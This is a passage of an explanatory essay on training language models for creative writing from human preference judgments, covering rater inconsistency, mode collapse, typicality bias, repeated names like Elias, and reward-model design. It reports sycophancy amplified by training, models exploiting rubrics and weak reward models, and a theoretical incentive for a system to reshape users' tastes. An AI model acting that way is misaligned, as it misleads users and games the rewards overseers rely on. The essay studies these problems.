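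Such features also leave out much of what people read for. You could shuffle the sentences of a story without changing their average length or the story's readability score. Marco and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure narrative engagement, allusions to other works or political outlook. The features also don't show whether a joke is funny. A developer could use them to notice that two groups of readers differ, but a model rewarded for matching an expert's preferred sentence rhythm might produce text that has the right rhythm and makes no sense.

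### Can experts write their taste down?

Since trained readers can explain their choices in detail, a developer might ask them for their criteria and give those to the model. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to this with nine experts who had scored business proposals on six qualities, such as technical validity and innovativeness. The experts later filled in a questionnaire about their background, their criteria and their reasoning on a few examples.

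The researchers used model editing, which directly changes selected weights in a model, to make Llama-3.1-8B score proposals as each of nine experts would. When the edits described only the expert's background, the model matched the expert's score exactly 29% of the time on average. Adding the expert's stated criteria lowered the match rate for seven of the nine experts by between 1 and 13 percentage points, left one unchanged, and raised one. When the edits also included the expert's reasoning, the match rate was still lower than with background alone for seven of the nine.

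Lin and colleagues suggest that experts rely partly on knowledge they can't put into words. They also note that the questionnaire came after the scoring, so some answers may be rationalisations. Either could be true, but the result may also reflect the model, which has only 8 billion parameters. A larger one might make better use of written criteria, especially if it could read them in a prompt. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against rubrics in general.

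Exact matching is also a harsh test, because when an expert gave a 5, a 4 counts as just as wrong as a 1. When the experts rescored some proposals about three months later, only 37.5% of their scores stayed the same. A model fine-tuned on each expert's scores matched them 33% of the time, almost as often as the experts matched themselves. But the experts' changed scores all moved by a single point, whereas the edited model missed by two points or more in 42% of cases. The rescoring percentages are all multiples of one eighth, so they may come from as few as eight cases.

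The result most discouraging for creative writing is that the edited models matched the experts' scores for innovativeness only 4% of the time, compared with 36% for technical validity. Experts' choices are probably a safer guide to their taste than their descriptions of it. A developer who does write a rubric can check it against those choices before training on it.

### A model for one listener

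Using a single rater removes disagreement between people. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer and researcher, tried this between November 2019 and January 2020 and described the results in *GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation*. Branwen had trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to write folk tunes as text. Over 23 rounds, Branwen compared pairs of tunes, listening to about ten seconds of each, and used the choices to train a reward model and then GPT-2 itself.

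After about 7,400 ratings, Branwen compared tunes from before and after this training without knowing which was which. The trained model's tunes won 93 of 210 comparisons, or 44%, so there was no sign of improvement. Branwen suspected the main problem was too few ratings, since some earlier text tasks had needed up to 60,000. The reward model was also weak. It gave good scores to tunes that repeated the same few notes, so Branwen had to write a list of such patterns to reject automatically.

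Current models start with far more knowledge and may need far fewer ratings. The experiment is still a useful warning that a music model learns a person's taste only indirectly, through a reward model, even when that taste is consistent.

### Whose taste to use

Expert readers pay closer attention, so they notice stock phrases that other people may enjoy the first time they see them. This matters for a model with millions of users, because a phrase that pleases in one excerpt can become tiresome by the hundredth, and a single comparison doesn't capture that. For a similar reason, the consensual assessment technique requires judges who know the kind of work they are judging, and Hume also thought that true judges needed practice.

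But the trained readers in this experiment were all between 25 and 35, lived in the United States and had taken master's degrees (MFAs) at a small set of programmes. Several worried that such programmes make writers sound alike. One told Chakrabarty and Dhillon that AI's homogenising voice was no different from "the homogenizing impulse of American MFA programs". A developer who trained a model on these readers' judgments might impose one school's taste on people who find it cold or difficult.

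The case for training on popular taste is stronger when a model writes for the public. People know what they enjoy, and a company that overrules them needs a better reason than its raters' prestige. The preference for AI text also isn't limited to one sample. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a *New York Times* quiz in which more than 86,000 readers compared passages and 54% preferred the AI ones.

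The main objection is that people who read a short passage once, quickly, favor whatever is easiest to take in. Many people also disagreed with the majorities of 54% and 57%. And college-educated native English speakers with spotless records on a crowdwork site don't represent the public well, so a developer who wants to capture popular taste would have to recruit much more widely.

Following each user's own taste seems to avoid the conflict, because someone who loves Wallace's sentences can have them while everyone else gets shorter ones. But that taste is hard to learn from the few judgments most users will give, some of which they would reverse a month later. Personalised reward models are designed to need fewer judgments from each user by using what different people's tastes have in common. A deeper problem is that people often ask for writing that someone else will read, so a model that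 has learned only what the user likes could serve that user badly. A wedding speech has to please the guests, and a short story may have to please a magazine's editor.

I think the intended reader's taste should therefore take priority, whether that reader is the user, an audience the user names or the general public. Expert judgments are most useful for finding faults that those readers would come to dislike with more exposure. Developers could test whether this happens by asking general readers to judge many outputs from the same model over several weeks. If the readers still enjoy what the experts reject, the experts' objection is a difference in taste and shouldn't decide the reward for writing meant for those readers.

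## What happens to a model's writing when it is optimised against these judgments?

Training can turn a modest preference among raters into near-total dominance in what the model writes. The formula for an ideally trained model shows how far this can go:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(score / β)

where β is again the strength of the penalty for drift. In the example with three groups of readers, the compromise story D beat each rival two times in three, which put its score ln 2 higher. Suppose the starting model writes each of the four stories a quarter of the time. With β at 0.1, training multiplies D's odds by e^(ln 2 / 0.1), which is 2^10, or 1,024. D then makes up 1,024 of every 1,027 stories.

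| β | Training multiplies D's odds by | D's share of the output |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 1 | 25% |
| 1 | 2 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 57% |
| 0.2 | 32 | 91% |
| 0.1 | 1,024 | 99.7% |

The average value of a story to a reader falls from 3.75 to 3.00, while the average reward rises almost to its maximum. The starting model wrote story A, which group 1 loves, a quarter of the time, but the trained model writes it about once in a thousand stories. A better score could put a different story first, but it wouldn't restore the variety. If A led by the same margin, it would make up 99.7% of the output.

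GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, stress that mode collapse follows from the training objective, not from a malfunction of the algorithm. Each equal increase in reward multiplies an output's probability by the same factor. A weak penalty makes that factor large, so tiny differences in reward are enough to cause collapse. With the penalty's weight, β, at 0.001, a preference of 50.25% to 49.75% would multiply the odds of the preferred output over the other by about 22,000. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the pressure toward collapse to the goal of maximising average reward, which the penalty counteracts. Developers can stop training early or strengthen the penalty, but they then give up some of the improvement they wanted.

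### A tiebreak in favour of the familiar

If two stories have exactly the same score, training leaves their relative probabilities unchanged. A starting model that writes one joke six times as often as another, equally good one will still do so afterwards, as GX-Chen and colleagues point out. But raters may not treat the two jokes equally. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people prefer more typical text even when it is no better. They call this typicality bias and write the reward as

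score = true quality + α × log(old probability)

where α is the strength of the bias. Substituting this into the formula for the trained model gives

new probability ∝ (old probability)^(1 + α/β) × e^(true quality / β)

Suppose three jokes are equally good, and the starting model tells them 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. Without the bias, training leaves these shares unchanged. If α is 0.2 and β is 0.1, the exponent is 3, so we cube each probability and rescale, which gives 89%, 11% and 0.4%. The bias breaks ties between equally good answers, so it can have this effect even if it is too weak to make anyone choose a bad joke over a good one. Such ties are common when many answers are good.

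To measure α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people had rated chatbot answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same request with the same correctness rating, and measured how predictable each answer was to two large models without post-training. The more predictable answer tended to be rated more helpful. Each standard deviation of difference multiplied its odds of getting the higher rating by 1.42 or 1.47, depending on the model. Moving from one standard deviation below average predictability to one above raised an answer's chance of getting the higher rating by 17 to 19 percentage points, from about 41% to 59%.

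Zhang and colleagues found the same tendency in four other preference datasets, where the preferred answer was the more predictable one 54% to 62% of the time. But GPT-4 made the judgments in one of those datasets, and some of the judgments in another weren't human either. This second test also didn't hold correctness constant.

The HelpSteer result is good evidence that raters tend to prefer predictable answers, but weaker evidence that they prefer them because those answers are familiar. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, grammar and organisation, and the clearer one is probably also more predictable. The dataset also consists of general assistant answers rather than fiction. The closest evidence on stories comes from Tutone and colleagues, whose readers rated predictable stories only slightly higher.

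The measured α also can't be put straight into the formula, because Zhang and colleagues measured predictability as an average per token, while the formula uses the probability of the whole text. If every candidate is 500 tokens long, an α of 0.57 on the per-token scale is only about 0.001 on the whole-text scale, and with β at 0.1 the exponent is 1.01. For 20-token jokes, the exponent is about 1.3. So the theory explains why a bias towards the typical would narrow a model's writing, but these measurements don't show that the bias accounts for most of the narrowing.

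### Asking for several answers

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, verbalized sampling, requires no training. Someone who repeatedly asks a model for a joke about coffee will keep getting its most typical coffee joke. With verbalized sampling, the user instead asks for five jokes and the probability of each. The most typical answer to that request is a varied set, which may resemble the spread of jokes in the model's pretraining data.

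This made poems, stories and jokes 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied in meaning, according to an automatic measure. An AI judge found little loss of quality overall, though smaller models lost some. People who rated pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar) also found the output more varied.

| Task | One at a time | A list of five | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
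| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all the gain came from asking for a list. Asking for probabilities seems to matter more for poems and stories. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) later tested the method on simple questions with many correct answers, comparing it with a plain request for all of them. With up to 100 answers, asking for probabilities raised the share of correct answers that Llama 8B found from 92% to 94%, but lowered GPT-4o's from 93% to 87%. That test didn't involve creative writing, where the original results were most favourable.

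If a different request brings back other jokes after mode collapse, the model has retained them. Training has only made them very unlikely answers to the ordinary request, which is the one most people make.

### The river of time

Different models might collapse onto different answers, so people who use several would still see some variety. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Artificial Hivemind*, using 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations. They sampled 50 answers to each request from each of more than 70 models and converted every answer to an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Two embeddings have a similarity of 1 if they point in the same direction.

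For 79% of the combinations of model and request, the model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two models wrote identical mottos for a self-help page, though both were Qwen models from the same company. When asked for a metaphor about time, 25 models mostly wrote that time is a river, while a smaller group of answers compared it to a weaver.

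Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, reanalysed part of this data and collected new answers from 15 more recent models. Their main objection is to Jiang and colleagues' baseline, the similarity between answers to unrelated requests, which averages about 0.1. Any two sensible answers to the same request will be more alike than that because they share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary. Schaeffer and colleagues found that even answers expressing different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, had a median similarity of about 0.7.

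Between 20% and 32% of these pairs of answers with different ideas exceeded 0.8, depending on how the researchers identified the ideas. Jiang and colleagues had reported 61% for all pairs of answers to the same request, using a sampling method meant to increase variety. Models do repeat themselves, but less than the original comparison suggested.

The claim that the models' metaphors for time fell into two groups was also wrong, because most answers used the same metaphor, a river. In the original researchers' data from 43 models, 90% of the answers used a river and 3% used weaving. Among the 15 newer models, 81% used a river. Time was also one of the least varied of the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried, so it makes the lack of variety look worse than it usually is.

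Neither study shows whether people would do better. The river is one of the oldest metaphors for time, and people asked for one might choose it just as often. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot to find out, but suspected that crowd workers had used a language model to write most of their answers.

Jiang and colleagues also collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers. Reward models' scores followed the average human rating less closely among answers that people liked about equally. Some of that drop is unavoidable because these answers vary less in quality. It is still a bad sign, because training turns an accidental difference in score between two equally good answers into a much larger difference in how often the model writes them.

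### Elias the lighthouse keeper

Names allow a better comparison with human writing because researchers can count them in novels. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) asked four models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI to write a story, without specifying a topic. Of the 20,000 stories they collected, 88.3% contained at least one of 11 words, including the names Elias, Mara and Elara, and professions such as clockmaker and librarian. A lighthouse appeared in 51% of the stories, and Claude Haiku 4.5 titled 56% of its stories "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

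The name Elias appeared about 900 times as often in these stories as in a collection of 2,700 contemporary English-language novels. Amateur stories from Reddit used the 11 words about as rarely as the novels did, so amateur writing doesn't explain the models' overuse of them either.

A vague request probably makes the problem worse, but more detailed ones don't remove it. In *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026), 20 models wrote 44,782 stories in four languages, nearly all of them built around five given images. On average, a model given no instructions about names used its most common name for more than a fifth of its named characters. Two characters drawn at random from a model's stories had the same name 7.3% of the time, as would happen if the model chose evenly among only 14 names.

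The names in the stories don't simply reflect parents' choices. In English, Spanish and German, none of the five most frequent names in the stories was among the five most frequent in official registers. In French, Léo led both lists, but it accounted for 16.6% of the characters and 0.7% of births.

Mozo Quesada and colleagues also tried to remove the repetition. Telling the models to avoid clichéd names had no significant effect. Forbidding each model's 20 favourite names helped, but other names took their place (one model began using "Hemlock"), and the share of English characters with a real registered name fell from 52% to 20%. The chance of a shared name fell to 0.4% only with a program that counted names across all the stories and steered later choices away from frequent ones.

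### Imitation or preference?

Raters may not be to blame for all this. The example answers that a model imitates before it is trained on ratings could narrow its writing on their own if they are too alike. To separate the stages, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) used Olmo 3 in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* Olmo 3 is a family of models for which the Allen Institute for AI has released the training data and versions from every stage of training. Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 answers per request on 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning.

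The table shows how much variety each stage removed or added, as a percentage of the model's variety before post-training.

| Version | Imitation | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

The Think version imitated answers from only two other models, while the Instruct version learned from a broader mix. Both finished at nearly the same level, but Think lost almost everything in the imitation stage, which left little for DPO to remove. The comparison is slightly imperfect because Instruct's imitation training started from the Think version.

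Zhang and colleagues found a similar split in Tulu 3, another family of open models. Its variety score on poems was 45.4% before post-training, 20.8% after imitation and 10.8% after preference training with DPO. Imitation caused more of the drop, and DPO then roughly halved the remaining score.

Versions of Olmo 3 trained only with rewards, without imitation or DPO, kept 93% of their variety. Those rewards mostly concerned mathematics, code and following instructions, and none of them scored creative writing. The result shows that reinforcement learning can preserve most of the variety in a model's stories when the stories aren't rewarded, but it doesn't show whether that holds when the rewards are based on readers' taste.

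The effects of imitation and preference training are also harder to separate than the stages suggest. The example answers came mostly from other language models that had already been through post-training. A model that imitates them may inherit a narrowness that began with people's preferences several models earlier. Nobody has traced this through a whole chain of models, so it remains a plausible guess.

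Hamilton and Mimno tried to trace the origin of the lighthouse stories. The 11 words were rare in Olmo 3's pretraining data. In its post-training data, they found 78,958 stories, of which 3,053, or just under 4%, contained at least one of the words. The share rose from 3.0% of the stories in the imitation data to 8.0% in the DPO data and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data.

A small set of examples could in principle have such a large effect. Going from 4% to 88% means multiplying the odds by almost 190. Under the formula, with β at 0.1, a score lead of only 0.52 would do that, which corresponds to raters choosing such a story 63% of the time. A mild preference would therefore be enough, though this calculation doesn't show that raters had one.

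The tracing leaves several gaps. A story counted among the 3,053 if it mentioned a baker or a mayor, so many of them may have nothing to do with lighthouses. For the DPO data, Hamilton and Mimno looked only at the preferred answers. DPO trains a model on the difference between the two answers in a pair, so if the rejected stories had just as many lighthouses, those pairs would not have taught the model to favour them. A stronger test would be to retrain the model without the 3,053 stories and see whether Elias disappears.

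Hamilton and Mimno also guess at why this pattern prevailed. Many of the other stories in the data were fan fiction about copyrighted characters or contained adult material. If training taught the model to avoid both, stories about a kindly old man in a lighthouse may have been among the safest options left.

### Better stories, and more of the same

The trained models may still write well. On creative writing, the Think and Instruct versions of Olmo 3 lost about 63% of their variety, yet an AI judge preferred their stories to the starting model's more than 97% of the time. The versions that learned only from rewards kept nearly all their variety and won about half of their comparisons. Earlier comparisons with human readers showed that AI judges have their own biases, but a 97% win rate is too high to dismiss. Some of the lost variety was probably worthless, since a model without post-training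 often wanders off the subject.

The narrowing is also easy to miss from the wording alone. After training, the Think version's stories used a much greater variety of words and phrases than the starting model's, but their meanings were more alike. By one measure, 16 stories from the starting model were as varied as about seven entirely different stories, while 16 from the trained model were as varied as fewer than three.

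Repetition is visible only across many stories, so a rater who compares two can't tell that the model has already written the same one ten thousand times. A reward model that scores each output separately can't detect this either, so training rewards the thousandth story with a character named Elias as much as the first. Mozo Quesada and colleagues had three people compare 44 pairs of stories without knowing how the names had been chosen. The readers showed no significant preference between the ordinary stories and those from the program that kept names from repeating, whether they judged creativity, the names or which story they would rather read.

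Sameness may not matter to someone who wants one bedtime story, but it matters to someone who asks for a new story every night, to a magazine that receives hundreds of similar submissions, and to a writer who wants ideas that other writers won't have.

Better prompts recover some of the variety. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling images, the share of classifiable answers that used the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. But the number of distinct ideas didn't rise significantly, and they didn't test whether the metaphors were any good. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that prompting or sampling alone can't solve the problem, but they tested only one such change, switching off the model's written reasoning, so their result is compatible with the gains from other prompts.

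### A small bias towards agreement

A preference for the familiar is hard to study in fiction because nobody can say for certain that the familiar story was the worse one. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to go along with a user's beliefs even when they are false, is easier to study on factual questions because researchers can check whether the belief is true.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) applies the same formula to this case. Suppose a model agrees with a user's mistake 20% of the time, and raters prefer the agreeing answer to the correction 55% of the time. If all agreeing answers share one score and all corrections share another, the two scores differ by 0.20. With β at 0.1, training on this slight preference multiplies the odds of agreeing by 7.4, which raises the model's rate of agreement from 20% to 65%.

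Real answers vary in score, and the formula gives enormous weight to the highest-scoring ones. Shapira and colleagues prove that training makes agreement more common exactly when agreeing answers have the higher average of e^(score/β), which can happen even if their average score is lower. For example, if every correction scores 1, while 99% of agreeing answers score 0 and the remaining 1% score 2, then with β at 0.1 the average of e^(score/β) is about 220 times higher for agreeing answers. Similarly, if a phrase usually makes a story worse but the reward model badly overrates it in a particular kind of story, training would push the model toward writing that kind of story with that phrase.

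To see how often reward models favour agreement, researchers took factual questions and added a sign that the user believed a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions.

Shapira and colleagues then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of answers grew, sycophancy became more common on the questions where the reward favoured agreement and less common on the others. So optimisation strengthens whichever tendency the reward already favours, and on most of these questions the reward favoured the truth.

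This study is the best evidence that a bias in a reward can grow under optimisation, and the mechanism doesn't depend on the subject matter. It doesn't prove that typicality bias has had the same effect on fiction. Proving that would require measuring how a reward model scores familiar and unfamiliar stories of equal quality, then training a model against it. Shapira and colleagues also suspect, but did not test, that people who judge answers to their own questions reward agreement more than independent raters do. This bears on creative work because a novelist who rates a chatbot's comments on their own chapter is in a similar position.

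### When people learn from the model

Models trained on people's judgments may also influence people in turn. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, found that help from AI made people's individual stories more creative but also more alike. Karouzos and colleagues cite later experiments in which people who wrote with a language model produced less varied content and people who brainstormed with ChatGPT had less distinct ideas.

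However, *How AI ideas affect the creativity, diversity, and evolution of human ideas* (Ashkinaze et al., 2025) found that seeing many AI ideas made a group's own ideas more varied, though individual ideas were no more creative. Each participant saw ideas from earlier participants mixed with ideas from ChatGPT. The effect of AI help may depend on whether people see one suggestion they are likely to adopt or a range of ideas to react to.

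These experiments concern what people produce with AI's help or just after seeing its ideas. There is some evidence that AI also affects language more broadly. Yakura and colleagues (2024) found that words ChatGPT uses unusually often, such as "delve", became more common in recorded academic talks after its release. However, some speakers may have been reading scripts that ChatGPT helped write, and a change in vocabulary doesn't show that people's taste in stories has changed.

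If reading AI fiction did change readers' tastes, the effect on training could be large in either direction. Suppose a starting model writes lighthouse stories half the time, and 55% of raters prefer them to its other stories. With β at 0.1, the trained model writes lighthouse stories 88% of the time. The developers later collect new judgments from people who have been reading the trained model's stories, and train the same starting model again. If one in ten of the people who preferred other stories now prefer lighthouse stories, 59.5% of raters favour them, and their share of the model's output rises to 98%. If instead one in ten of the people who preferred lighthouse stories have tired of them and now prefer other stories, 49.5% favour them, and their share falls to 45%.

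The studies of repeated exposure to paintings don't make clear which is more likely, but the lighthouse example shows that training could magnify a shift in taste far too small for most surveys to detect.

The loop can occur even if nobody's taste changes. If crowd workers submit a language model's answers as their own, as Schaeffer and colleagues suspected in their pilot, some of the "human" judgments that developers buy may already come from AI, and a new model trained on them would learn an older model's preferences.

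In both cases the model drifts without any incentive to influence people. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll et al., 2024) analyses what happens when there is such an incentive. Most training methods assume that people's preferences stay fixed. If a system can change those preferences and is rewarded for how satisfied people are later, it can earn as much reward by making people easier to please as by satisfying the preferences they already have. The paper compares eight ways of defining the system's goal when preferences can change. Each one either allows influence that people wouldn't want or makes the system too cautious to be useful.

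Whether this applies to a story-writing model depends on how its developers calculate the reward. A model rewarded for each story separately gains nothing from changing what a reader will like next month. But if the reward depends on how long people stay subscribed, or how highly they rate its stories over a year, the model could gain by changing their tastes, for example by teaching them to love stories about lighthouses. This is a theoretical prediction, and the evidence on AI fiction doesn't yet show it happening.

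## Which training methods cope with unstable judgments?

No training method handles every kind of instability. Asking a rater the same question twice can reveal that an answer doesn't reflect a real preference, but it can't reconcile two raters with settled, opposite tastes. Predicting a separate score for each rater preserves those differences, but doesn't address a preference that all the raters picked up from the same prizes and school anthologies. Developers therefore need to know which problem they have before they choose a method.

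### Asking better questions

The easiest remedies change the rating form and leave the training procedure alone. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% of the items, which would give 500 repeats in a project with 10,000 ratings. If raters made the same choice again 70% of the time, the 500 repeats would estimate that figure with a standard error of about 2 percentage points. But if 100 people did the rating, each would have only five repeats, and the standard error for one person would be about 20 points. Developers could use this many repeats to learn which kinds of request produce unstable answers, but not which raters to trust.

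Raters also need a way to decline to choose. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, point out that RLHF forms don't let raters pick "neither", and argue that forcing a choice between two undesirable texts doesn't improve the model. A form should offer "both are bad", "both are equally good" and "I have no preference" as separate options because they mean different things. "Both are bad" is especially useful because the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the differences between scores. A reward model fitted to comparisons between bad stories can learn which is less bad, but it can't learn from those choices that both are bad.

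Ranking three or more texts yields more information from the same reading than choosing between pairs. Raters' first choices can also reveal groups with opposing tastes that pairwise choices hide. However, a ranking can't show that a rater would choose A over B, B over C, and C over A if asked about each pair separately. Developers who use rankings should include some separate pairs to check for this inconsistency.

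### Keeping disagreement

An ordinary reward model reduces divided opinions to one score per story, and ranking stories by that score roughly matches a Borda count. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a distributional reward model, which predicts a range of scores for each output. A wide range is a sign that something outside the data affects the judgments. Developers can then use the low end of the range as the reward instead of the middle. In the experiment with harmful requests, this made the reward model less likely to give a harmful answer the higher score.

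Rewarding the low end of the range of judgments makes less sense for fiction, because it would favour compromises that nobody loves over stories that some readers love and others hate. A wide range also doesn't show whether readers disagree with each other or each reader's own judgment is unstable.

When raters give numbers, some of their disagreement is only about how to use the scale. One person's scores may run from 60 to 80 and another's from 20 to 100. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, corrects for this by fitting a line for each rater:

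rater's score = slope × reward model's score + offset + noise

The offset shows how generous the rater is, and the slope shows how far they spread their scores. A line fitted to a handful of ratings is unreliable, so Raj moves each estimate toward the average for all raters:

corrected value = w × (rater's own estimate) + (1 − w) × (average)

w = τ² / (τ² + V)

Here τ² is the variance of true offsets across raters, and V is the sampling variance of this rater's estimated offset. Suppose the average offset is 50, the estimate from a rater's own scores is 70, and τ² is 100. With few ratings, V might be 300, which makes w 0.25 and the corrected offset 55. With many ratings, V might be 25, which makes w 0.8 and the corrected offset 66.

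Raj tested this on 1,394 people from PRISM, the dataset of scores for chatbot answers. The typical error in predicting a person's score fell 8.6%, from 25.5 to 23.3 points on a 100-point scale. Most of this gain remained when Raj shuffled the reward model's scores, so it came from knowing how generously each person scored answers.

The reward model still ordered 68.3% of pairs correctly. That figure could hardly have changed, because stretching and shifting a person's scores doesn't alter their order as long as the slope is positive. The method therefore corrects for differences in how people use the scale, but not for differences in their tastes. It may also remove useful information, because someone with a steep slope could either like extreme numbers or feel more strongly about what they read.

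### Personalising without a stable preference

A personalised reward model lets the ranking differ between people. It suits a reader with a stable preference, such as one who has loved long sentences for years. But if a reader has no stable preference, the model will usually infer one anyway.

Suppose a person chooses between stories by tossing a coin, and a developer checks 20 of their choices against ten unrelated features, such as humour, length and sad endings. Each feature has about a 12% chance of seeming to explain at least 14 of the 20 choices, as either a like or a dislike, and the chance that at least one of the ten does so is about 71%. Optimisation would then amplify this chance pattern. If the person seems to prefer humour by 14 choices to 6, the best-fitting gap in score between humorous and other stories is about 0.85. With β at 0.1, the ideal trained model multiplies the odds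 of a humorous story by almost 5,000, even though the person has no preference for humour.

With more data, developers could identify a rater who chooses at random, but not one whose preferences depend on the setting. Someone who rates stories only on the train home may consistently choose the lighter one, and a personalised model will predict that they want lighter stories on holiday too. Shrinking each personal model toward the average, as Raj does with slopes and offsets, protects against chance variation but not against this error. Developers would have to repeat comparisons in different settings and personalise only for preferences that stay the same.

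Predicting a person's taste also doesn't guarantee that a language model will learn to satisfy it. Raj cites a benchmark on which the best reward models predicted individual preferences 75.9% of the time. On another, a reward model's accuracy had a rank correlation of only 0.08 to 0.31 with the accuracy of the language model that used it.

### Learning from edits

Edits give more specific feedback than a choice between two stories, because they identify the sentences an editor wanted to change and supply better versions. Chakrabarty and colleagues started with 1,282 AI-written paragraphs that professional writers had edited, with about eight edits in each. They trained reward models on 1,000 of them and kept the rest for validation and testing. They assumed that the edited version was better, and also used the writers' scores from 1 to 10 for each paragraph before and after editing.

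The Writing Quality Benchmark, built to test these models, combines five existing datasets and has 4,729 comparisons. The table shows how often an AI detector, OpenAI's o3 and the best of these models each agreed with the human verdicts.

| What the pairs compare | Judges | Pairs | Trained on edits | AI detector | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human and AI texts | Experts | 1,120 | 99.8% | 100.0% | 67.7% |
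| Longer stories by people and AI | Experts | 144 | 80.6% | 72.6% | 85.4% |
| AI paragraphs and expert edits | Experts | 1,206 | 72.6% | 56.5% | 41.4% |
| Two human texts | Experts | 300 | 67.3% | 47.3% | 67.5% |
| Chatbot answers | Crowd | 1,959 | 51.0% | 48.4% | 59.6% |

The best model's overall score of 74.3% is the plain average of the five figures, so the 144 long stories count as much as the 1,959 chatbot answers. If every pair counted equally, the score would be 70%. The first row is also little evidence of taste, since a program that only detects AI writing does just as well. The 67.3% on pairs of human texts is better evidence that the model learned something about quality, although o3 did equally well there without training on edits.

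The model trained on expert edits predicted the crowd's judgments no better than chance. Chakrabarty and colleagues suggest that this is because the crowd's judgments are broader and noisier. Noise can't be the whole reason, because o3 reached almost 60% on the same pairs. The model learned the experts' taste, which didn't carry over to the crowd.

They then tested the reward model on new writing. For each of 100 AI drafts of fiction, non-fiction and marketing, another model produced 20 edited versions. Edits that scored below the draft were excluded, and nine professional writers ranked the draft, the highest-scoring edit and a randomly chosen edit. The average ranks were 1.58 for the highest-scoring edit, 2.09 for the random one and 2.26 for the draft. An individual writer agreed with the reward model only 55% of the time when two texts scored within half a point of each other, but 80%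 of the time when they were more than three points apart.

This result is useful because a developer could ignore small gaps instead of letting training magnify them. However, the experiment only involved choosing among 20 versions. Training a language model against the same scores would search much harder for texts that the reward model overrates.

Edits are also limited as a source of quality, because an improved AI draft may still be far from excellent. To train their model to score human writing, Chakrabarty and colleagues added 100 paragraphs by five award-winning authors and scored each one 10. They gave 7.5 to each of 80 paragraphs that students and graduates of writing programmes had published in literary magazines. The retrained model rated award-winning authors, including some outside its training set, above all the language models it scored. But developers who label texts this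 way build authors' reputations into the reward, including whatever luck helped to create them.

### Asking for reasons

Raters can also explain their choices. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, split experts' explanations into separate points and rewarded an AI judge only when it chose the right text for reasons similar to the experts'. In one example, a request for short advertisements, the expert rejected one answer mainly because it omitted the product's name and exceeded the length limit. OpenAI's o3-mini made the same choice but praised emojis and formatting, and matched none of the expert's four points.

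Training the judge on verdicts alone made its reasoning worse. The share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. When the reward also depended on the reasons, that share fell almost to zero. A language model trained with the judge rewarded for both scored 69.1% on the creative writing part of a standard benchmark, compared with 62.0% for one trained with the verdict-only judge.

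The evidence that the judge learned why people like a story is weaker. Its agreement with human reasons rose from 25% to 37% on general tasks, but only from 23.9% to 25.3% on creative writing. Wang and colleagues attribute the higher writing score to requirements hidden in creative requests, such as word limits and compulsory elements. If they are right, the reasons mostly helped the judge assess these requirements, which come closer to having right answers than other parts of writing do.

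Li, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Creativity*, built a generative reward model for stories. They started with more than 4,000 pairs of stories that professional screenwriters had compared, and asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to explain each choice. They kept about 1,400 explanations, from cases where Gemini chose the same story as the screenwriter whichever story came first. They used the remaining pairs, and others on which several AI models agreed, for a second stage of training.

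The finished reward model matched screenwriters' judgments on 68.3% of 500 test pairs, compared with 60.0% for Gemini and 54.1% for an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model of the same size. Human annotators also preferred stories from a model trained with the new reward 62.7% of the time over stories from a model trained the same way but with the Bradley-Terry reward.

Explanations lowered accuracy on LitBench, so they don't help everywhere. LitBench's models had about ten times as many human comparisons to learn from, and explanations may be more useful when judgments are scarce. Li and colleagues' result is also harder to interpret because their paper gives conflicting accounts of where the labels came from. The main text describes the first 4,000 as the screenwriters' own, while an appendix attributes the preference data to language models. Even if the screenwriters did write those labels,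 every explanation comes from a pair where Gemini already agreed with the screenwriter, so the choices Gemini disagreed with enter the training without explanations. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their reward model reflects its particular annotators.

### Rubrics and the person who writes them

Criteria can make an AI judge more consistent, but a model trained on them for long enough learns to exploit them. Motwani and colleagues showed this by training small models on one criterion each, such as plot coherence or character development. The models kept improving on their criterion for all 200 steps, but an AI judge's ratings of their stories' overall quality peaked at about step 100 and then fell. Training on a complete but fixed rubric also raised the reward almost to its maximum, but the stories did not improve steadily.

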